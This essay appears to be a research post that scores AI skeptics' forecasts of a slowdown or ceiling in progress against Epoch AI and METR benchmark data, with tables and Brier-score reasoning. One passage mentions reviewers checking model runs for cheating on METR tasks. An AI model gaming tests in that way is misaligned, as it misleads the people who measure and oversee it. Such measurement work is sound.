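The essay's text thus supports Marcus's later description of it better than Lovely's, but he also forecast a slowdown in it. That forecast is more prominent than its word count suggests, because the few sentences about slowing best match the title, and many more people see a title than read 5,000 words.

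### What text alone cannot teach

LeCun, by then chief AI scientist at Meta, mocked the essay's title. But in 2022 he too predicted limits on what language models could do, and some were more absolute than Marcus's.

LeCun made the most concrete forecast in a podcast interview that January. He said it is obvious to anyone that if you push a table, an object on it will move too. He believed that no text in the world explains this, so a machine trained purely on text, even an imaginary "GPT-5000", would never learn it, however powerful it was. The claim specifies a method and a level, and "never" rules out scaling as a solution. It doesn't define what would count as having learned the fact, so it is unclear whether correctly answering a question about the table would be enough.

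That August, the philosopher Jacob Browning and LeCun published a general version of the argument in the Noema magazine essay *AI and the limits of language*. They argued that language compresses knowledge and leaves much of it out. Words are good at describing separate objects and their relations, but poor at conveying an irregular shape or the movements needed to surf a wave. People understand each other because they share a great deal of knowledge that nobody has put into words. A system that learns only from words therefore gets a small part of human knowledge, even if that part touches on every subject. It might explain long division without being able to do it.

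They forecast a limit rather than a slowdown, concluding that such a system would never come close to human intelligence even if its training went on "until the heat death of the universe".

The claim is hard to test for two reasons. First, Browning and LeCun expected language models to seem to approximate human intelligence to anyone who looked only at the surface, so a defender could dismiss a good result as superficial. Second, the claim covers only models trained on "language alone". GPT-3 fit that description, but OpenAI trained GPT-4, released seven months after the essay, on images as well as text. Using GPT-4 to confirm or refute the claim would therefore test a different method from the one Browning and LeCun named. The essay also makes a claim about the models of its time that is much easier to check, that they had the "attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph".

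In another 2022 interview, with the technology site ZDNet, LeCun called current deep learning methods "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. ZDNet used a stronger headline, which said that today's approaches would never lead to true intelligence, and Marcus noted that this was not a verbatim quotation. LeCun also compared the field to people who had built a ladder and wanted to reach the moon. Marcus had used the same image in 2012 and complained that LeCun had repeated his arguments without credit. The two now largely agreed that current methods had a ceiling. LeCun proposed adding a learned "world model", a component that predicts how a situation will develop and what an action would change.

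An article in The Conversation argued that a large language model would never understand language as humans do "without having a humanlike body", along with human senses, purposes and ways of life. This is a ceiling claim, hedged only by "in our view". The article also reported testing whether GPT-3 could tell which objects would serve an unusual purpose, such as fanning a flame with a paper map, and said the model could only fake such knowledge. GPT-4 answered the three test questions correctly, which counts against extending this present-limit claim to the newer model. But the article did not treat correct answers as enough to show understanding, or as refuting the ceiling claim.

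### Errors that multiply

In 2023 LeCun shifted his criticism from what the models learn from to how they generate text. An auto-regressive model generates one token at a time, adding each to the text it uses to choose the next. On 4 February LeCun (2023) posted a thread, *On the highway towards Human-Level AI*, in which he called large language models an "off-ramp". He clarified at once that he meant models that "auto-regressively & reactively" predict the next word. "They can neither plan nor reason," he wrote, which is a present-limit claim. Calling them an off-ramp is a ceiling claim, because it implies that they won't reach human-level AI even if they improve quickly.

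LeCun added that transformers, the type of network these models use, were still "clearly a component of the solution" if they formed part of a larger system that could reason and plan. The Next Web (2024) reported that by April 2024 he was also calling language models "a distraction, a dead end", though he still considered them useful. A score for the 2023 forecast should be based on the milder wording, including the exception for transformers within a larger system.

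He gave a mathematical argument the following month. On 24 March he took part in an NYU debate, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, speaking for the side that said yes. He then posted the argument in a thread, which a Japanese notes page reproduces under the title *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "auto-regressive LLMs always go wrong"). Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer off the set of correct paths. Then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

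(1 − *e*)^*n*

If *e* is 1 in 1,000, a 100-token answer is correct 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun wrote that training could make *e* smaller, but that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He said this also applied to training on human ratings of a model's answers. The solution would be a model that was equally fluent without being auto-regressive.

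Under this formula, if training cuts *e* to 1 in 10,000, the 1,000-token answer is correct 90% of the time instead of 37%, and reliability doesn't fall to 37% until 10,000 tokens. Each tenfold cut in *e* allows answers about ten times as long at the same reliability. The argument therefore rules out perfection, but it limits the length of answer that a model can get right most of the time only if training can't push *e* below some value. LeCun gave no such value. The formula also holds only if every token carries the same independent risk and a wrong turn is final, so it doesn't describe a model that notices and corrects its mistakes.

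LeCun, who is often quoted as saying that such models are "doomed", used the word about several different things. In 2022 Browning and LeCun wrote that language models were doomed to a shallow understanding. Northeastern Global News' *Will large language models survive the coming AI innovation?* quotes LeCun as saying, in a May 2023 lecture at Northeastern University, that the effort to curate data for a good language model was "doomed to failure in the long-run". He argued that a few thousand paid workers could not rate answers on all of human knowledge, and that the task would take millions of volunteers, vetted as Wikipedia's are. That is a limit on one way of correcting the models, and the remedy is more labour. The sentence "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" appears on a slide that LeCun (2024) used at Harvard in March 2024. Without the surrounding argument, it could mean that the models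 will never reach human-level intelligence, that they will never be reliable or that something better will replace them.

In a talk at Northeastern, LeCun did predict that they would be replaced. According to an attendee's notes, *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he said that "5 years from now, no one in their right mind will use them", which puts the deadline at May 2028. This is a forecast that people will abandon a technology for a better one, which would require the field to advance quickly. It is not a claim about the rate of progress or a ceiling on it.

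The score depends on what counts as a replacement. According to the notes, the faults of auto-regressive models are "not fixable with current architecture", but a planner or a chain of thought on top of the model could solve the problem. In a chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and an auto-regressive model writes those steps one token at a time too. If LeCun allowed that exception, a model could satisfy it and still be auto-regressive. But the remark may be the note-taker's own, so it is safest to record the forecast both with and without the exception. By the university's account, LeCun also invited the audience at the same event to think of language models "in the long run" as a kind of Wikipedia that people can talk to, which is hard to reconcile with the models lasting only five years.

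LeCun (2023) made his plainest statement about scaling on 23 October 2023, when he wrote that auto-regressive models had very limited reasoning and planning abilities, and that this "will not be fixed by making them bigger" or by training them on more data. The first part is a claim about a present limit, and the second is a forecast that pure scaling has a ceiling.

### After GPT-4

Some critics of GPT-4 made no forecast. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) tested it on 21 varied problems. The title is unqualified, but the abstract is more cautious, giving reasons to be "highly skeptical of GPT-4's ability to reason". Arkoudas also called GPT-4 a very substantial improvement across the board over its predecessor, GPT-3.5, which is compatible with doubting that it can reason.

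Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made the clearest forecast of a slowdown. He told the German newspaper Handelsblatt in October 2023 that there were many reasons to believe GPT technology had reached a plateau, according to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*. He acknowledged that many good people at OpenAI disagreed and that he could be wrong. BizPac Review (2023) printed a translation of the interview in which he says, "We have reached a plateau".

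Gates was forecasting the size of the next improvement, not a level that GPT models would never get past, although The Decoder also uses the word "ceiling" for this remark. He compared GPT-5 with GPT-4, so the release of GPT-5 would show whether he was right, provided people could agree on what "much better" means. His own standard was the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he called "incredible", but that jump took two releases, and it would be harsh to expect the same of one.

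Gates also expected developers to make AI cheaper and more reliable within two to five years. Handelsblatt reported in the same article that he predicted both rapid progress and stagnation, which is fair if the progress refers to cost and reliability and the stagnation to the leap between versions. In February of that year, he had told Forbes that he had not believed OpenAI's approach would scale without explicit symbolic logic, but that the company had convinced him otherwise.

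### The later wordings and the combined count

| Author and date | Wording or claim | Hedge, condition or date | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, February 2020 | "like waiting for a miracle" | Larger training corpora alone; no date | Ceiling on pure scaling |
| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | GPT-3 fails at physical, social and other reasoning | GPT-3 only | Present limit |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No text-trained model will learn that an object moves with its table | Text only; no date | Ceiling |
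| Marcus, March 2022 | GPT-3 cannot "reason about the most basic everyday phenomena" | GPT-3 only | Present limit |
| Marcus, March 2022 | "we may already be running into scaling limits" | "May"; "already" | Rate |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Scaling laws "might not hold forever" | "Might"; no date | None; raises a possibility |
| Marcus, March 2022 | "very likely going to need to revisit" symbols | "Very likely"; no date | Ceiling |
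| Marcus, March 2022 | "No single AI approach will ever be enough on its own" | Exception for hybrids; no date | Ceiling |
| Browning and LeCun, August 2022 | "will never approximate human intelligence" | Language alone; no date | Ceiling |
| Browning and LeCun, August 2022 | "attention span and memory of roughly a paragraph" | Models of the time | Present limit |
| LeCun, 2022 | "necessary but not sufficient" | "I think"; no date | Ceiling |
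| LeCun, February 2023 | "an off-ramp" | Exception for larger systems that can plan; no date | Ceiling |
| LeCun, February 2023 | "They can neither plan nor reason" | Auto-regressive models | Present limit |
| LeCun, March 2023 | "cannot eliminate the problem entirely" | Exception for models that are not auto-regressive | Ceiling |
| The Conversation, 2023 | "not without having a humanlike body" | "In our view"; no date | Ceiling |
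| LeCun, May 2023 | "no one in their right mind will use them" | By May 2028 | None; forecasts replacement |
| LeCun, May 2023 | "doomed to failure in the long-run" | Curating data with paid raters | Ceiling |
| Arkoudas, August 2023 | "highly skeptical of GPT-4's ability to reason" | GPT-4 only | Present limit |
| LeCun, October 2023 | "will not be fixed by making them bigger" | More size and data; no date | Ceiling on pure scaling |
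| Gates, October 2023 | "We have reached a plateau" | Could be wrong; GPT-5 against GPT-4 | Rate |

This table has 20 wordings and the one for the earlier period has 13, not counting titles or headlines. Of the 33 wordings, 6 are rate claims (18%), 16 are ceiling claims (48%), 6 are present-limit claims, 2 are funding claims, and 3 fit none of the four kinds.

The share that forecast a slowdown depends a little on how strict the scorer is. Chollet's remark about the slowest progress in five years described the past, so a strict scorer would leave it out, which reduces the share to 5 in 33, or 15%. A generous scorer would keep it and add two of Marcus's statements, that deep learning "may well be approaching" a wall and that the scaling laws "might not hold forever", which raises the share to 8 in 33, or 24%.

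The wordings come from eight authors or teams, counting Marcus and Davis as one and LeCun and Browning as another. Four of the eight (Chollet, Pesenti, Marcus and Gates) made at least one rate claim. LeCun accounts for half of the later wordings and 7 of the 11 later ceiling claims, so the ceiling total partly reflects how often he repeated himself.

The sample is hand-picked and favours well-known people and clear wording. Gates is in it because his forecast is so plainly about a slowdown. The percentages describe only these 33 wordings and don't show how many skeptics in general expected progress to slow.

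## Scoring the forecasts of a slowdown

Scoring the six rate claims means comparing the rate of progress before and after some date. Hardly any of the claims specify a measure of progress, so the scorer has to choose one and make several other choices as well.

### Choices that can change a verdict

Whether a slowdown occurred can depend on how progress is measured. Suppose the longest task a model can complete grows from 5 minutes to 10 in one year and to 18 in the next. Measured in minutes, progress sped up, because the yearly gain rose from 5 minutes to 8, but measured in percentages it slowed down, because the growth rate fell from 100% to 80%.

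Scoring these forecasts also requires an earlier trend for comparison. Of the two measures that cover language models most broadly, the one from the evaluation group METR begins with GPT-2 in 2019, and the one from Epoch AI has usable data only from December 2021. Neither can show whether progress was slower in 2019 than in 2015, which is roughly what a strict test of the earliest forecasts would require.

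The period measured matters just as much. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In Epoch AI's data, the best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, a gain of 0.3 points in almost a year. Over the following year it rose by 16 points. Anyone who stopped measuring in February 2024 would have recorded a near halt, although part of it may be noise, because GPT-4's score is uncertain by about 5 points either way.

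Finally, "progress" can mean progress in AI as a whole or only the progress that comes from pure scaling. Epoch AI estimates that better software cuts the training compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year, on top of the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. If the two effects multiply, pure scaling accounts for a little under half of the combined improvement. A forecast about scaling alone should be tested against that share, but no published index isolates it.

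### What the measures show

Epoch AI looked for a change of speed in its index using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the models that set a new record, which left 17 points, and fitted two straight lines that meet at the best-fitting date, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date (90% interval 6 to 11) and by 15.5 afterwards (13 to 18). When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the data, the two-line model beat a single line 80% to 90% of the time, depending on the size of the penalty for the extra line. The scores from before 2023 are much less certain than the later ones.

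The follow-up, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), used a harder test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each predicted the later part. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the general index, METR's measure of task length and an index of mathematics tests. Two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and their developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. Scores jumped when these models arrived, and the models then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

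The fourth measure, an index built from a test called WeirdML, showed no change in speed. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions, but notes that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

Using data to the summer of 2026, Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. The rate for other models is the best available proxy for progress from scaling alone, but not a very good one. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used about 30% more training compute than GPT-4, yet it scored nearly 4 points higher, so much of that gain came from something other than scale.

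METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, run each model on every task six times, and fit a curve that relates its success rate to task length. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model takes.

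METR's first results, in March 2025, showed that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) published a revision in January that increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
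| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first row hardly changes because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. In the other rows, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. But on both sets of tasks, growth is faster when measured from a more recent starting point.

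The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A gain of 39 points in 13 months is fast, but the index is too new to show whether progress sped up, because there is no earlier rate to compare it with.

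Two investigations inside companies reached different answers about the latest period. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already fast. Outsiders can't check much of this, since *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

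Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Decrypt reported that month, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment. Google and METR disagree about whether progress has sped up, though their findings concern different companies. The disagreement hardly matters for scoring a forecast of a slowdown, because steady progress also contradicts that forecast.

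### Objections to the measures

All these figures depend on tests, which can show little further progress once scores near the maximum. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the top score rose from 49% for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 87% for Grok 4 in July 2025, according to Epoch AI. The next year's gain could not exceed 13 points, however good the models became. Since May 2026, METR has similarly warned that its tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in their paper's title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

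This objection is sound, but the bias it describes favours the skeptics. When models score near the maximum on a test, their progress looks slower than it is, so this effect is unlikely to explain a measured speed-up. The usual remedy is to link tests of different difficulty. For its mathematics index, Epoch AI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty *b* for each question, with the chance of a correct answer depending on θ − *b*. Harder questions can then extend the scale once the easy ones no longer distinguish between models.

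A second worry is that developers may train on test questions, or on material so similar that scores rise without any wider improvement. METR keeps some of its tasks private and requires the companies that run the models for it not to keep the data. Its reviewers also check suspicious runs for cheating. Even if training on test material does inflate scores, inflating every model's score equally would raise the trend without changing its slope, so the inflation would have to keep growing to hide a slowdown.

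It may well have grown in one respect. Computers can check answers in programming and mathematics, which suits reinforcement learning, and companies have concentrated on these areas. Epoch AI says its three accelerating measures come mostly from these two areas and that other work may not have sped up as much. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. METR replies that follow-up studies in other fields found similar exponential growth, though from very different starting levels.

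The choice of tasks also affects individual scores. METR's revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. For 26 of the 31 longest tasks, METR estimated how long people take instead of measuring it. These problems make the exact doubling time less certain, but they matter less for judging whether progress slowed after 2019, because neither version of the test suggests that it did.

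In January 2026, the newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted what AI would do that year, and it scored the predictions in August. They covered video games, party planning, film-making, game design and mathematics. It estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Progress in logistics and video was roughly on schedule, while mathematics was far ahead, which fits Epoch AI's warning about uneven gains. These scores measure progress against one person's expectations, so they can't replace an index, but they don't depend on a fixed set of test questions.

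### The disappointing training runs of late 2024

The best evidence for a slowdown came from the laboratories. In November 2024 The Information reported on Orion, a model OpenAI was developing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that he expected it to be significantly better than the previous flagship model. Some employees who used it said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One said it might be no better at coding. Employees and researchers blamed a shortage of good training text, and said that adding text written by AI made the new model resemble the old ones.

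Reuters reported delays and disappointing results at several major laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had championed scaling, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. "The 2010s were the age of scaling," he said. Lovely collected these reports in the Obsolete Newsletter and pointed out that Sutskever's new company had far less money than its rivals, which gave him a reason to play down scale.

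OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its score on the index broadly supports what the employees said. On Epoch AI's earlier version of the scale, an improved form of GPT-3 scored 104.6, GPT-4 scored 125.8 and GPT-4.5 scored 137.2. The 11-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was about half the previous gain, though the estimate for the GPT-3 model is very rough. GPT-4.5 also scored about 5 points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier.

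But GPT-4.5 had not fallen behind the trend for models without reasoning. In Epoch AI's later data, it is about 2 points above that trend line, which runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 itself. It was disappointing compared with GPT-4's leap and with what reasoning models were starting to do.

The field as a whole then sped up. The best score on the index rose from 142.7 for o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Lovely had allowed for this in November 2024, when he wrote that the return on larger pretraining runs, rather than deep learning broadly, seemed to be levelling off. He thought o1's approach might offer another path but doubted that it would be affordable. OpenAI's chart showed that steady gains required repeatedly multiplying the computing time spent on each answer, which is another case of diminishing returns.

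These reports are good evidence that by late 2024 a bigger pretraining run no longer produced the kind of leap that GPT-4 had been, but they don't support the earlier rate claims. They don't cover vision and speech in 2017. They also come too late to support the claim that scaling was "already" meeting its limits in March 2022, because GPT-4, the leap OpenAI's employees judged Orion against, came out a year after that. A forecaster who had written in 2022 that returns on pretraining would drop within three years would have a strong case, but that forecast is not among the six rate claims.

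In June 2024 Lovely predicted that the next generation of language models would bring a much smaller jump than the one from "GPT-3/3.5 to 4". He was right if GPT-4.5 is the next generation and GPT-3 is the baseline. He was wrong if the baseline is GPT-3.5, because the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was only 7 points. If GPT-5 is the next generation, he was wrong on either baseline. In November 2024 he expected AI to keep improving, but more slowly than in the dozen years since AlexNet. No index covers those twelve years, but progress after November 2024 was faster than in any earlier period that Epoch AI or METR has measured.

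### Verdicts on the rate claims

**Chollet on vision, December 2017.** Chollet was correct that progress slowed in the years he named, in both percentage points and proportion. In the annual ImageNet contest, the winning error rate fell from about 15% in 2012 to 3.6% in 2015, an average cut of 38% a year. It then fell to 3.0% in 2016 and 2.3% in 2017, or about 20% a year. It is less clear how much this slowdown reflects on deep learning, because there was little room left to improve on the test.

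**Chollet on speech, December 2017.** Chollet's claim was half correct. On Switchboard, a standard test that uses recorded telephone conversations, IBM's researchers reported getting 8.0% of words wrong in 2015, and Microsoft's reported 5.9% in 2016 and 5.1% in 2017. The error rate fell by 26% in the first year and 14% in the second, which fits "diminishing returns" in 2017 but not obviously in 2016. By 2017 the systems were making about as many mistakes as professional transcribers, so this test also left little room for measurable improvement.

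**Chollet on deep learning in general, by October 2018.** This forecast can't be scored because he compared the pace of progress at the time with that of the previous five years, and neither general measure goes back that far. Using a few individual tests instead would let the scorer decide the result by choosing the tests.

Pesenti's July 2019 forecast that "it will go slower" was right if "it" meant growth in compute. That growth fell from about elevenfold a year in OpenAI's study to fivefold a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate, though the comparison is loose because Epoch AI's figure is for language models. If "it" meant the gains from compute, the forecast was wrong, since METR's series shows no slowing in the seven years that followed. Pesenti had said that better software might make up the difference, and it seems to have made up much of it.

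**Pesenti, December 2019.** Spending on the largest experiments did stop growing tenfold a year, as his figures implied it would. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. His upper limit was wrong, though. Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, a nine-figure sum. Even from $1 million, growth of 3.5-fold a year reaches $100 million in under four years. The field has so far sustained the rate of progress that he called unsustainable.

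**Marcus's March 2022** forecast was wrong, if we read it as a hedged claim about the rate of progress, as recorded earlier. Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5 to 15 March 2022, five days after his essay. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon was 9 seconds for a version of GPT-3, 36 seconds for a version of GPT-3.5 and over 5 minutes for GPT-4. It grew fourfold in the 22 months before the essay and ninefold in the year after. These estimates come from very short tasks and have wide margins of error, but they suggest that progress sped up rather than slowed.

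The fairest defence of Marcus is that he was writing about returns on size, and these models differ in more than size. But OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from much smaller models, so the relation between scale and prediction error still held a year after he suggested it might be failing. Returns per unit of compute were diminishing in 2022, but Kaplan and colleagues had already said the same in 2020. If Marcus gets credit for that claim, so do they, and it no longer counts as a forecast of trouble.

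**Gates** described the state of AI fairly in October 2023, but his forecast was wrong. He spoke in the middle of the flat year on Epoch AI's index, and nothing clearly better than GPT-4 appeared for several months. However, his forecast was about GPT-5, which scored 24 points above GPT-4. His standard was the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. On METR's original tasks, time horizon grew roughly 130-fold over those two releases, or about 12-fold per release, though GPT-2's horizon of 2 or 3 seconds is barely measurable. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 26-fold.

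Gates's defenders could say that he was right about GPT technology as it stood in 2023, and that GPT-5, a reasoning model, added something new. The relevant test would then be GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model. It gained 11 points in two years, which is hard to call a plateau. Whether reasoning counts as new is a question for the discussion of the ceiling claims.

| Claim | Progress of all AI | Narrower reading |
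|---|---|---|
| Chollet, vision | Not his subject | Correct for 2016 and 2017; test nearly full |
| Chollet, speech | Not his subject | Correct for 2017, doubtful for 2016 |
| Chollet, deep learning in general | Not scorable | Not scorable |
| Pesenti, July 2019 | Wrong so far | Correct on growth in compute |
| Pesenti, December 2019 | Wrong so far | Correct on growth in spending; wrong on the cost limit |
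| Marcus, March 2022 | Wrong | Wrong about 2022; true of returns per unit of compute, as already known |
| Gates, October 2023 | Wrong | Wrong for GPT-5; doubtful for GPT-4.5 |

The table has seven rows because Chollet's first claim covers two fields. The narrowest and best-dated claim scored best, partly by luck, because Chollet was mostly describing years that had already passed. The generous scorer's two extra claims, Marcus's "approaching a wall" of 2018 and his remark that scaling laws might not hold forever, are undated, so there is no set period in which to look for a slowdown. The first was wrong if "approaching" meant within five years, but the second can't be wrong because Marcus said only that the laws might fail at some point.

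### Verdicts on the funding claims

Scoring a forecast of an AI winter requires specifying how far funding must fall and how long it must stay down. A reasonable threshold is annual investment at or below half its earlier peak for two years.

No such winter had happened by late 2026. The closest was in 2022, when private investment in AI fell 26.7% to $91.9 billion, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2023. The 2025 edition reports a 44.5% rise in 2024. A scorer who counted any fall of at least a quarter as a winter, however brief, could therefore declare one in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. This is a good reason to fix the threshold before looking at the figures.

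Later signs point the same way, though they measure other things. Training costs have kept multiplying. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Customer revenue can grow quickly while investors lose money, so these figures help in judging whether a winter is likely but don't settle whether one has begun.

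More than eight years after Piekniewski forecast a winter "sooner rather than later," he has been proved wrong about the timing, but whether a winter will come remains open until one does. He tied the forecast to autonomous vehicles, which did arrive far more slowly than their promoters had promised. Even so, investment in them held up for a while. Companies developing them apparently raised more than $12 billion in 2021, above the yearly average for the previous decade.

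In January 2018, Marcus warned only that a funding downturn "could" follow if driverless cars disappointed. We can therefore conclude only that several years of disappointment with driverless cars did not bring that downturn. His financial warnings from August 2023 onwards are separate forecasts, and no fall of half had confirmed them by late 2026 either.

### How much a "may" is worth

So far, a forecast has counted as wrong if the predicted event did not happen. That test is too crude for a forecast that something "may" happen, because its author has admitted that it may not.

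The standard tool for scoring uncertain forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

Marcus wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits". If the verdict above is right and the slowdown did not happen, his score depends on what probability "may" meant. At 30%, the error is 0.3² = 0.09, much better than the 0.25 for a coin toss. At 70%, it is 0.7² = 0.49, which is much worse. Someone who scores the essay's unhedged title instead could reasonably put it near 100% and record an error of almost 1.

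| Reading of the claim | Error if no slowdown | Error if slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| "May" as 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| "May" as 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Title, taken as 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A scorer who reads "may" as 30% for friends and 70% for opponents can make the same record look more than five times worse for an opponent. The forecaster can also reinterpret the hedge afterwards, recalling a mild warning if nothing happened and a firm prediction if something did. Scorers can prevent this by choosing a number for each hedge before looking at the outcomes, using it for everyone, and giving a second score with a different number to show how much depends on the choice. Marcus's score depends on it a great deal. If his "may" meant 30%, he thought a slowdown unlikely, and his critics have little to accuse him of on this sentence.

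Probabilities make forecasts easier to score, but people can still disagree about whether the event happened. Planned Obsolescence gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Several systems got full marks on it, so the squared error is 0.04. Planned Obsolescence also gave a 20% chance that AI would write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. By August AI had proved more than a dozen open results, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper unaided. The squared error is 0.64 if the mathematics is enough, or 0.04 if the writing must also be good enough and still isn't by the end of the year.

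## Scoring the forecasts that new ideas would be needed

A scorer can compare a slowdown forecast with a measured rate. A ceiling claim is harder to score because the scorer needs to know what level the method had to reach, which ideas counted as old on the day of the forecast, and which later changes count as new. Most of the 16 ceiling claims omit at least one of these.

If a system reaches the level with something new added, the claim isn't refuted, but this doesn't prove the addition was necessary, since the old method might have got there later with more data or compute. To show that it was, someone would have to spend the same amount without the addition and fail to reach the level. Laboratories rarely do this at full scale, because it means paying for a model they expect to be worse.

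### What developers added to pure scaling

GPT-3 was close to pure scaling. Developers have since added five main things:

- Training on human feedback: people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning steers the model towards answers that the second network rates highly.
- Written step-by-step reasoning: the model produces a chain of thought and can use its earlier steps as it continues.
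- Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: the model attempts problems that a computer can mark, such as sums or programs with tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely.
- Extra computing time per question: the model reasons at greater length, or tries many times and selects one result.
- Tools: the model writes a search query, some program code or a formal proof, an ordinary program processes it, and the output goes back to the model.

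Most of these ideas were older than their use in leading language models.

| Addition | Early use | Use in a prominent language model |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Video games and simulated robots, 2017 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
| Written reasoning | "Scratchpads" for arithmetic and code, 2021 | Google's PaLM, 2022 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable results | Atari game scores, by 2015 | OpenAI's o1, 2024 |
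| Extra computing time per question | AlphaGo's search through moves, 2016 | OpenAI's o1, 2024 |
| Tools | WebGPT's web searches, 2021 | ChatGPT's code interpreter, 2023 |

DeepMind had already combined neural networks with game scores and with search when Chollet wrote his blog post in 2017. The best-known early work on human feedback came out in June 2017, before Marcus's paper of January 2018. By March 2022, when Marcus published his Nautilus essay, all five additions existed in some form. The essay quotes an absurd answer about eating a sock from "a new effort by OpenAI", almost certainly InstructGPT, which was trained with human feedback. Marcus therefore can't claim human feedback as one of the missing ideas.

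### Three rules for what counts as new

The verdicts below use three rules for what counts as a new idea. Under the **scaling rule**, anything beyond more data, parameters and computing power counts. Under the **network rule**, only a change in the network or its training principle counts. Under the **symbol rule**, only explicit symbolic machinery inside the system, such as a code interpreter or a proof checker, counts.

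All five additions are new under the scaling rule, and only tools are new under the symbol rule. None is new under the network rule if reinforcement learning counts as an established way to train neural networks. It probably should, because Marcus described DeepMind's Atari system in 2018 as combining deep learning and reinforcement learning. A scorer who treats the move from predicting text to earning rewards as a new principle will get verdicts much closer to the scaling rule's.

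Seven of the 16 claims are about general, human-level or humanlike intelligence. They remain open under every rule, because no system has reached that level by any agreed standard. Two more can't be scored, because Marcus didn't say at what level deep learning was "approaching a wall", and LeCun didn't say how good a model would have to be before paid raters couldn't produce it. The choice of rule matters for the remaining seven.

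| Claim | Scaling rule | Network rule | Symbol rule | Rule nearest the author's exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet, 2017: deep learning can't turn product descriptions into code | Refuted for short functions | Refuted | Refuted for short functions | Symbol |
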